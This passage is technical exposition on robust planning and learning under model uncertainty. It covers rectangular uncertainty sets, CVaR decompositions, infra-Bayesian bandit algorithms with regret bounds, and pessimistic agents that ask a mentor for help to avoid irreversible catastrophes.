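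Robust planning takes only modest extra computation when each set has a convenient shape. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, say that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", because for sets based on relative entropy, finding the worst distribution reduces to a search over a single number. In Iyengar's tests, however, which used a related kind of set and unoptimised code, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

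### A wind that cannot turn

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst-case probabilities for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the set of models is rectangular, which here means that the probabilities at one step don't restrict the probabilities at another.

Suppose an agent has to drive a vehicle across an exposed bridge twice, once in each direction. A steady wind blows along the bridge all day, but the agent doesn't know which way. The wind delays the crossing that goes against it by 10 minutes and has no effect on the other. A sheltered detour adds 15 minutes in total. If the agent plans backwards with the robust Bellman equation, it finds a worst-case delay of 10 minutes for the return crossing and another 10 for the outward crossing. The total of 20 minutes is longer than the detour's 15, so it takes the detour. But a 20-minute delay would require the wind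 to reverse between the crossings. An agent that knows the wind is constant expects a delay of exactly 10 minutes whichever way it blows, so it takes the bridge.

The agent can sometimes repair the model by adding memory to the state. If the state after the first crossing records whether the vehicle met a headwind, the model can exclude a second headwind, and the recursion gives the correct figure of 10. Adding memory is easy here because one crossing reveals the wind completely. When each step gives only a weak clue, the state has to summarise every clue so far, and the number of states can grow enormously.

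There can also be links between actions in the same state, or between visits to the same state on different days. Suppose the vehicle now makes one trip a day for 100 days and has a choice of two routes, one of which has roadworks that add 10 minutes. The agent's worst case depends on how many of these links the model captures.

| What the model allows | Best policy | Worst expected delay over 100 days |
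|---|---|---|
| Roadworks on whichever route the vehicle takes | Either route | 1,000 minutes |
| Roadworks on one route each day, possibly a different one | Toss a coin every day | 500 minutes |
| Roadworks on the same route every day | Toss a coin on the first day, then keep to the clear route | 5 minutes |

In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) call the first kind of model *(s, a)-rectangular* because the worst case is separate for every state and action. It always has an optimal deterministic policy. The second kind is *s-rectangular*, with a separate worst case for each state but not for each action. It is less pessimistic, but the agent may have to randomise, as it does here.

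The third model is not rectangular, and the agent does so well in it because it learns from the first trip. An agent that tossed a coin every day would still expect 500 minutes of delay, even if the roadworks never moved. More generally, Iyengar proved for (s, a)-rectangular sets that if a policy applies the same rule at every visit to a state, its worst case is the same whether the unknown probabilities are fixed or can change between visits. Knowing that they are fixed helps only an agent that remembers what happened on earlier visits. The transformer agent therefore loses nothing by allowing the breakdown rate to vary from day to day, provided it considers only policies that ignore the past.

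Whether the assumption is reasonable depends partly on how fast conditions change. Iyengar compares routing cars with routing data. By the time a car returns to the same junction, the traffic may well have changed, so treating each visit separately makes sense. A data packet can return to the same node almost at once, when the delays are probably still the same.

### Why linked uncertainties are hard to compute

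Wiesemann and colleagues proved that finding the true worst case is NP-hard in general when the agent describes the links accurately. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is hard even when the policy is fixed and the agent only wants to know how badly that policy could do.

With a rectangular set, an agent can find the worst case by solving a small problem for each state. Links between steps prevent this, because the chance of a whole sequence of events is a product of the chances at each step. If the same unknown probability *q* governs two steps, the chance that exactly one goes wrong is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is largest in the middle of the range, at *q* = 1/2. An agent can check every value of one unknown, but with thousands of linked unknowns, the expected reward can have a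 huge number of low points, and finding one doesn't show that it is the lowest. Even 30 yes-or-no facts, each affecting many steps, can combine in about a billion ways.

A common solution is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular. This still gives a valid bound, like the 20 minutes for the bridge, but *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) warns that the resulting policy is too conservative and may do poorly on new data. Researchers have also studied links that keep the problem manageable, such as transition probabilities that depend on a few shared factors, as both crossings depend on the wind. Ho and colleagues report a recent proof that the two kinds of rectangular set are essentially the only sets that allow step-by-step planning whatever the rewards are.

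Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for s-rectangular sets. Ho and colleagues solved such problems several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, and often took only a logarithmic factor longer than solving ordinary Markov decision processes. Designers therefore have less reason to choose the more pessimistic (s, a)-rectangular model just because it is easier to solve.

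### Tail risk over a whole run

A robust policy protects the agent's average reward when its probabilities are wrong. Even when they are right, the agent may also care about its worst runs. It can then use CVaR, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases, in two ways. A *static* measure takes the CVaR of the total loss over the whole run. A *step-by-step* measure works backward from the last step, at each step taking the CVaR of that step's loss plus the result from the step after it.

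Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of losing 100 on each of two independent days and measures risk by its average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Its total loss is 200 with probability 1% and 100 with probability 18%, so the static CVaR is (0.01 × 200 + 0.09 × 100)/0.1, or 110. The step-by-step calculation starts with the second day, which has a CVaR of 100. Adding this to the first day's loss gives either 100 or 200, and the CVaR of that is 200. Over 30 such days, the static figure is about 610 and the step-by-step figure is 3,000, the loss if every day goes wrong.

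The gap has the same cause as the 20-minute delay on the bridge. CVaR over the worst 10% is the largest expected loss an opponent can cause by making outcomes up to ten times as likely. The static measure applies this limit once, to whole runs, so the chance of two losses can rise from 1% to 10%. The step-by-step measure applies it separately each day, so the chance of two losses can rise to 100%.

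Static CVaR has a clearer meaning, but the agent can't plan for it with the ordinary Bellman equation. Suppose the agent can insure against the second day's loss for 8 units. If it insures only after losing 100 on the first day, its CVaR falls from 110 to 108. Insuring after a good first day doesn't reduce the CVaR, because the worst 10% of runs all begin with a loss. Whether the agent should insure therefore depends on the first day's result, even though the second day's risk is the same either way. An agent using the step-by-step measure would insure in both cases and pay up to 100 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100.

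The agent can plan correctly for static CVaR by adding its accumulated loss to the state. It picks a reserve, as in the minimisation formula for CVaR, plans to minimise the expected loss beyond that reserve, and repeats this for other reserves to find the best one. Accumulated loss can take any value on a continuous scale, so many researchers considered this method too slow and used a shortcut that records a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the shortcut can give the wrong answer, however finely the agent divides the scale of risk levels.

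In their counterexample, an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and tries to maximize its average reward over the worst half of cases. In B it receives 10. In A it can take a sure 0, or gamble on a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half is the cases that start in A, which average 0. If it gambles, the worst half is the 20% of cases where it loses 50 and another 30% where it receives 10, which average −14. The best achievable worst-half average is therefore 0, but the shortcut gives 4.

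The shortcut divides the worst half of outcomes between A and B and looks for the split that is worst for the agent. For a fixed policy this gives the right CVaR. When it searches for the best policy, though, the shortcut picks the best action separately for each split. If 60% of the worst cases come from A, the gamble and the sure 0 both average 0 there, so the total is 0.4 × 10, or 4. With less weight on A the sure 0 gives more than 4, and with more weight on A the gamble does, so the shortcut settles on the 60% split and returns 4. But a real agent has to choose its action before it knows the split. The worst split for the sure 0 puts all the weight on A, which gives 0, and the worst split for the gamble gives −14. The shortcut may even select the gamble, because the two actions tie at the 60% split.

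Hau and colleagues find the error in several published algorithms and in an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect it went unnoticed because the method works for evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that record accumulated reward are unaffected, and a similar shortcut is valid for value at risk. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) adds that no single policy based on these recorded risk levels can be best for every starting level. In one example, such a policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same recorded level of 0.5.

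### What robustness gains and costs

In the early 2000s, Iyengar compared robust and ordinary planning in small simulations. At each step the agent could stop and collect a reward, or accept a penalty to continue and move at random to another state. The smaller problems had 100 states and ten steps. Iyengar generated the true transition probabilities at random, estimated them from a simulated record of a million moves, and computed an ordinary policy and robust ones based on confidence sets at different levels. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimates were exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case within the confidence sets. Iyengar suggests that the loss was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

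The 2.5 is less impressive than it sounds, because the robust policy maximises the worst case over the same sets that Iyengar used to compare the two policies, so it could not have done worse. The simulations show how large the advantage can be if the sets are right, but not how the policies would perform if the world changed in a way the sets left out. Iyengar called the results preliminary.

Earlier work was much more pessimistic. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learning method based on maximin. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, report that Chris Gaskett tested this degree of pessimism in 2003 and found that it did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder version, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it has some chance of taking the worst action instead of the best.

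Extreme pessimism can backfire, as it does with the transformer. A breakdown is possible at either load, so an agent following Heger's rule expects one every day it runs the transformer. It therefore sees no advantage in half load and runs at full load for the extra 3 units. A robust agent with a range of 0.05 to 0.4 is less pessimistic but more careful, because it still believes its choice affects the chance of a breakdown.

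Robust methods also need a starting model. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes the usual approach in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns a policy from rewards. Designers train the agent in a simulator whose transition probabilities lie at the centre of each set, then deploy it in the physical world, whose probabilities they assume lie within the sets. This works only if the simulator is accurate enough for that assumption to hold.

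Cohen and Hutter object that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can't meet this condition safely. To estimate all the transition probabilities, it would have to explore everywhere, including the failures that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. The objection is strongest when the sets come only from the agent's own experience. Engineers can sometimes limit the chance of a failure using physical knowledge or tests on a spare transformer. If nothing is known about that chance, the agent can allow every probability from 0 to 1, and will then usually avoid the action. Neither approach helps with a failure that nobody has listed as a possible state.

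## Learning when no model the agent has is fully correct

In robust planning, someone must supply the sets of transition probabilities in advance. An agent that learns from experience usually relies on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the models it considers. When this holds, a Bayesian learner that gives the true model some initial weight will normally come to predict about as well as if it knew that model from the start.

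When none of an agent's models is correct, more data can make the agent surer of something false. Suppose the grid agent considers only two models, a constant storm probability of 0.1 and a constant 0.8, and starts with equal weight on each. The true probability is 0.4. After 200 nights with 80 storms, Bayes' rule makes the 0.1 model about 1.4 million times as likely as the other, because it fits the record slightly less badly. The agent then runs without reserve, expecting 98 units a night but earning an average of 32. Buying reserve would have earned 44, so the agent loses 12 units a night for as long as it continues.

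Engineers could fix this case by adding 0.4 to the list. Appel and Kosoy argue that no similar fix will work for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of that world would need an astronomically large number of states and the world's computational complexity is far beyond the agent's own.

Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated game, and each assumes that the other follows some fixed repeating pattern of moves. To learn Bob's pattern, Alice has to adjust her play to his moves, so she no longer follows a fixed pattern. If Bob learns the same way, both have the wrong models. Considering a larger set of strategies may not help, because learning which one the other player uses can require a strategy outside that set too. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a natural set of strategies that includes those needed to learn which one an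 opponent is using. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes this problem as still open despite recent progress. It adds that realizability also fails when Bob can predict what Alice will do, or when the two run similar source code.

One response is *agnostic learning*, which assumes nothing about the environment and aims only to do nearly as well as the best strategy on a given list. In repeated choice problems, the bound on the agent's shortfall grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so with a billion strategies it guarantees nothing until the agent has made about a billion choices. For infinite lists, there is often no guarantee. Another response accepts a permanent error proportional to the best model's distance from the truth. But this usually requires a model that is roughly right everywhere, and Appel and Kosoy point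 out that realistic approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others.

### A game with partly specified hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy proposed an alternative in a master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The learner still assumes that one of its hypotheses is true, but each hypothesis describes the environment only partially. This is a much weaker assumption. For example, the hypothesis that the storm probability is between 0.1 and 0.4 each night can be true even if the probability changes every night for reasons nobody understands.

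A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice among actions in which the agent sees only the result of the action it took. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and theorists call the actions "arms".) In a robust bandit, each hypothesis *h* gives a credal set *h*(*x*) of outcome distributions for every action *x*. The game has these steps:

1. Before the first round, nature fixes a true hypothesis *h*\* from a class that the agent knows. The agent doesn't learn which one it is.
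2. In each round, the agent chooses an action *x*.
3. Nature picks any distribution in *h*\*(*x*), and may base its pick on everything that has happened so far.
4. Chance draws an outcome *y* from that distribution. The agent sees *y* and receives a known reward *r*(*x*, *y*).

"Nature" covers whatever the agent cannot model, and need not be a real opponent.

The worst-case value of an action under *h* is its lower expectation, *v*ₕ(*x*) = min over *P* in *h*(*x*) of *E*ₚ[*r*(*x*, *y*)]. The value of the hypothesis, *V*ₕ, is the largest *v*ₕ(*x*) over all actions. If *h* is the true hypothesis, the agent's regret after *T* rounds is *TV*ₕ minus its expected total reward. Regret thus compares the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do within it. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

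Suppose the grid agent has two hypotheses, that the storm probability is between 0.1 and 0.4 or that it is between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the first, the best worst-case choice is to buy reserve, which is worth 44 a night. Under the second, the best worst-case choice is to shed load, which is worth 30 a night. The first hypothesis is true, but the agent sheds load for 50 nights before it has enough evidence to switch. If the storm probability is 0.4 every night, the agent earns 43,300 over 1,000 nights against a benchmark of 44,000, so its regret is 700.

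If the storm probability is 0.1 every night instead, the same agent earns 54,700. Its regret is then −10,700, even though running without reserve would have earned 98,000, so low regret does not require the agent to exploit the mild weather. A designer can change this by adding narrower hypotheses to the class, such as a storm probability between 0.1 and 0.2. Both this hypothesis and the wider one are true here, and the narrower one has a value of 76. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in the class must then earn at least about 76 a night. Appel and Kosoy note that this holds in general, so the agent exploits a favorable environment to the extent that its hypotheses can describe what makes it favorable.

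### Why the benchmark is not the best action in hindsight

The theory of *adversarial bandits* also lets rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, but it compares the agent with the single action that would have earned the most over the same rounds. This comparison requires that there be a fact about what each untaken action would have earned. The grid agent can work out these facts from its weather log, because storms don't depend on how it runs the grid.

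Other environments respond to the agent. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), the journal version of the thesis, Kosoy describes an algorithm that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fairly constant number of leisure trips, but they choose between the beach and the cinema for reasons that are hard to predict and may include the timing of the lights. Nature responds only to the settings the algorithm used. What drivers would have done under other settings is undefined, so the best setting in hindsight is undefined too.

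Even where it makes sense to compare an agent with the best policy in hindsight, the agent may have no hope of matching that policy. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, in some robust decision processes, regret against it must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose, for example, that an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 20 steps, and nature can set the final reward anywhere from 0 to 1. Nature fixes a code, hidden from the agent, and gives a reward of 1 only if all 20 presses match it. In hindsight, entering the code would have produced a reward of 1 every time, but the agent may have to try about a million sequences to find it. The worst-case benchmark is 0, since nature could have given no reward whatever the agent did.

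In the same example, an agent that never looks for the code has no regret under the weaker benchmark. A good regret bound therefore guarantees little when the true hypothesis has a low worst-case value.

### Optimistic about hypotheses, pessimistic within them

An agent with a modest number of actions can use a standard adversarial bandit algorithm, because any action's total reward in hindsight is at least its worst-case total. The traffic lights, however, have infinitely many settings, and a small change in setting might change traffic abruptly. Kosoy's algorithm handles such cases by learning about the hypotheses instead of each setting.

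The agent keeps a set of hypotheses that fit its observations so far. It finds the one with the highest worst-case value and plays that hypothesis's best action repeatedly. Once the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially, the agent discards the hypotheses that fit badly and starts again. If the chosen hypothesis is wrong, either the outcomes are still consistent with it and the agent earns at least that hypothesis's worst-case value, or they contradict it and the agent gains evidence against it.

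Kosoy proves that this algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Leaving out constants, regret is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound. In one example, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs each month to control three symptoms, one of which is too poorly understood to predict. The bound depends on the five unknown numbers that describe how the patient responds, not on how many drugs there are.

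The result covers only hypotheses that specify exact averages, such as a fixed total number of trips, and leave everything else free. Ranges are harder to handle, and Kosoy reports that regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis is only an inequality on the expected reward. The bound also gets worse when the outcomes a hypothesis allows barely touch the edge of what is possible, because a small error in an estimate can then change the worst case a lot. For example, a line that just touches a disc of radius 1 meets it at a single point, but moving the line inwards by 0.01 puts a stretch 0.28 long inside the disc.

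### From single choices to episodes

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks with many steps by treating a whole policy as one action and the whole run, or episode, as its outcome. To measure how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn, they adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary models. A good action should either earn nearly as much reward as possible or produce evidence that separates the hypotheses. The coefficient is roughly the regret that the agent still risks, even with the best mix of actions, if the true hypothesis is one it can't distinguish from its current prediction by observation.

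With credal sets, comparing a prediction with a hypothesis is not symmetric. If the agent predicts a storm probability of 0.2, the hypothesis "between 0.1 and 0.4" could have produced everything the agent expects to see, so observations that agree with the prediction can't rule that hypothesis out. But a prediction of "between 0.1 and 0.4" would not match the hypothesis "exactly 0.2" well.

The agent also needs predictions, and Appel and Kosoy generate them with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits, on average, if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore profit indefinitely, so the odds can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis.

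Another bettor, the pessimistic one, profits when the market expects too much reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the real reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The ordinary bettor can't correct this prediction because it is consistent with the hypothesis, but the pessimistic bettor can.

For robust decision processes with *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *T* episodes, this method has regret of order *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, which Tian and colleagues published in 2021, was of order *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3), but one factor of *H* comes from allowing larger total rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants as well, the new bound is smaller once *T* exceeds about *S*⁷*A*, which is 40 million episodes with ten states and four actions. If each episode also has ten steps, the new bound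 exceeds the agent's maximum possible loss until about 400,000 episodes have passed. Actual regret may be much lower than either bound, but the improvement is in the long-run rate, so it guarantees little for an agent that has to learn quickly.

The method is also too slow to run on large problems, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match its bound.

### An efficient learner

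Kosoy had run into the same obstacle with bandits. In a post about the thesis, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy calls it a useful test of whether learning with credal sets needs an impossible amount of data, and says an efficient algorithm was missing probably because nobody had got around to finding one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published one for a special case. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome.

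Suppose an agent chooses the settings of a factory. Each setting determines the expected total number of faults through an equation that the agent has to learn. Nature decides how many of the faults are minor, which cost 1 each, and how many are serious, which cost 3 each. The agent combines each setting and its average outcome into a single list of numbers. The true equation restricts these lists to a flat surface. The agent represents what it has learned about this surface with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is long in the directions its observations have shown to be possible.

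The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball. In the simpler of two versions, the agent plays one setting throughout each block of *n* rounds. It picks the setting whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best, but if some setting has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, it tries that setting first. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes and stretches the ellipsoid if the average lies outside it.

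If every fault so far has been minor, the agent hasn't learned that serious ones are possible, so it overestimates how well its settings can do. It still earns as much as it expects until serious faults appear, and then it stretches the ellipsoid. The agent therefore never has to learn about possibilities that never occur.

The proof bounds the regret from the two kinds of block separately. Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume is bounded, so the number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A block that causes a stretch may add up to about *n* to the regret. In any other block, the average outcome was already inside the ellipsoid, so the agent falls short by at most the noise in its averages, about 1/√*n* a round. Total regret is therefore about *n* log *n* + *T*/√*n*, and choosing *n* = *T*^(2/3) makes it roughly *T*^(2/3).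 Over a million rounds, the agent would play 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, with regret of order 10,000.

In the better version, the agent considers every outcome, including those outside the ellipsoid, but adds a penalty to an outcome's reward that increases with how far outside it lies. Instead of waiting for a block to end, the agent recalculates the block's average after each round and moves on as soon as the evidence against its ellipsoid reaches a threshold. It then loses only a few rounds to a surprising setting, instead of thousands. This reduces regret to order √*T*, or about 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can improve on that rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, where it is known to be the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from their notes, and that they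 had proved the weaker bound mostly themselves.

To choose a setting, the agent has to maximise over settings while minimising over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak convert the inner minimisation into an equivalent maximisation, leaving a single problem with at most nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems to any desired accuracy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This rules out the exponential growth that makes large problems impractical, though the algorithm may still be slow in practice.

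### Small changes that make learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several nearby problems are NP-hard. In one of them, the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. This case is important because the natural way to represent a finite list of possible observations is as the corners of a simplex. The doctor's three symptoms, each present or absent, give eight such corners.

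The problem is also NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations multiply three quantities instead of two. But if the actions form a simplex, the agent only needs to consider its corners, and a standard adversarial bandit algorithm is efficient. Kosoy's traffic light example is also outside the special case, because waiting time depends on light durations multiplied by traffic.

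In these hard cases, finding the best worst-case action is NP-hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak asked whether learning would become easy if the agent could solve that planning problem without using any compute. They found an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so the missing algorithm was not just an oversight. NP-hardness describes a whole family of problems, though, so an agent may still do well on the particular ones it faces.

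### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built a small agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update rule and tested it on repeated choices with no changing state. When they gave it a single probability distribution over models, it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

Another test had two arms, each with some chance of giving a reward of 1. The chances could change arbitrarily every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second arm because its lowest possible chance was higher. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints, and some of these took the first arm. If the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8, an agent that takes the first arm gets on average 0.5 less per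 round than the second arm would give. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest shortfall is 0.3 per round, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also have taken the second arm. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't specify, but most people given these ranges would choose a prior that leads to the same action. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here, by design, and would stay with the second arm however often the first one gave a reward. Over 1,000 rounds, it can earn 300 units less than an agent that knows the true chances. It still has no regret by the robust bandit measure, because it always earns at least 0.4 a round on average.

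The *trap bandit* allows some learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more but none for whether the world is risky, so it plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, and here they always take the arm with the highest expected reward.

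| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. On average, the trapped arm then yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 units per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once before it worked out which arm to avoid. The misinformed Bayesian typically pulled it more than 60 times. It probably kept pulling until the first catastrophe, which would have proved to it that the world was risky, since safe worlds have none. Choosing more randomly did not help much.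 A misinformed Bayesian that used *Thompson sampling*, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random according to the agent's current probabilities, still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

The Bayesian's prior of 1% for a risky world was wrong by a factor of 99. On the same figures, a Bayesian prefers the better-paying arm only if it puts the chance of a risky world below 4%, the point at which a gain of 0.4 in safe worlds balances a loss of 9.6 in risky ones. A Bayesian that started at 50%, or even 10%, would therefore have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, even though those priors are also far from correct. The experiment shows that worst-case planning protects an agent from a badly overconfident prior, but not that the agent does better than a Bayesian with a moderately cautious prior.

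In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent loses 0.4 on nearly every pull. It never discovers that its world is safe, because it avoids the only arm that could show this. The Bayesian agent has a catastrophe, which loses it 1,000 units, in 1.5% of runs. This adds an average of about 15 units of regret per run, so it still does better than the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret also keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues list this among the limits of their work, along with small sets of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes.

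They also tested the agent on *Newcomb's problem*, which has two boxes. One contains 1 unit, and the other contains 10 units only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the 1-unit box untouched. The agent left the 1-unit box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses in the trap bandit, Kosoy's optimistic algorithm would start with the safe one, because it has the higher worst-case value, and keep pulling the higher-reward arm until a catastrophe refuted it, much as the misinformed Bayesian did. Aryal and colleagues put both possibilities into one credal set, so their agent avoids the experiment altogether. How the designer groups the possibilities therefore affects whether the agent tries to find out which is true or prepares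 for either. The regret bounds allow the agent to experiment even when this is dangerous, because they treat a catastrophe as a large loss that the agent can make up for over many later rounds, even though no later rounds follow an irreversible catastrophe.

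## Avoiding irreversible harm through pessimism and requests for help

An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). Low average regret doesn't prevent risk from accumulating in this way. Suppose a learner's experiments add a 1/√*T* risk of disaster in each of *T* rounds. The added risk per round is 1% over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million, so the learner does better over a million rounds by the usual standard of average regret. But if it could continue after each disaster, it would expect 100 disasters in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, and the first disaster actually ends the run. To keep its total risk to 1% over 10,000 rounds, the agent needs an average risk per round of about one in a million.

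Trial and error alone can't prevent irreversible harm. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no evidence of which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Some theories avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, because every action there is equally bad.

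The agent therefore needs information from outside, and one source is a mentor who already acts safely.

### Pessimism over the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter combine a mentor with worst-case planning. Their agent starts with a weight for every world-model on a very long list and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the models with the most weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a chosen share β of its belief, then applies the worst-case expected value rule to them.

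Suppose the grid agent is considering a new way of routing power and has four models of how the network would respond. The table shows the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Weight | New routing | Usual routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers models A, B and C, which together have a weight of 0.97. The new routing is worth at least 0.7 under all three, so the agent adopts it. With β = 0.98, the agent must also consider D, under which the new routing is worth nothing, so it keeps the usual routing. An ordinary Bayesian would adopt the new routing, which has an expected reward of 0.82, against 0.59 for the usual routing. For the pessimistic agent, a model's weight determines only whether the model is in the set, so D counts as much as A once it is included.

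An agent like this seldom tries anything new, so it needs another way to learn. Before each step, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its current beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a positive random amount, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

For example, suppose the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent's own worst-case value is 0.5 and the drawn mentor would earn 0.8, the agent asks whenever the random amount is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If the drawn mentor would earn only 0.52, the agent asks 1% of the time. Because the random amount can be arbitrarily close to zero, the agent always has some chance of asking while it finds it plausible that the mentor would do better.

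The agent also asks the mentor for help whenever its own worst-case value is zero. So if every act might trigger a far-fetched disaster that leaves zero reward, the agent asks for help instead of switching between acts as the grid agent did.

### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events, such as the first collapse of a network. If a program within the agent's computing limits could recognise such an event, a sufficiently high β makes it very likely that the agent is never the first to cause it, though the mentor might be. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it beforehand.

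The proof uses a twin of the true world, which behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction *c* of the true world's weight. If β is high enough, the twin is in the agent's set, and any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another policy, or asks for help if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

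If *w* is the weight the agent initially gives the true world, the chance that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*). Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. To bring the bound to 1%, the designer has to set 1 − β to one ten-millionth, so the agent ignores almost nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent learns more about the world before it takes over. If this raised *w* to 0.5, then 1 − β could be fifty times larger.

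But the designer can't calculate *c* for an event that nobody has thought of. The theorem guarantees that for each event, some β below 1 is high enough, but it doesn't show how to find that β. A very high β also makes the agent avoid harmless novelties, because they have twins too. And the protection covers only the first occurrence, so if the mentor once causes a small blackout, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing another.

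### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite its caution, the agent's policy is in the long run worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. If the mentor could still do noticeably better, the agent would keep asking, and it would learn more from each answer about what the mentor does and what results.

The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For complicated environments, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument that the agent can do better than the mentor. Roughly speaking, an agent with β at 99% can use any pattern that it is 99% sure is real, and they think people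 miss many such patterns.

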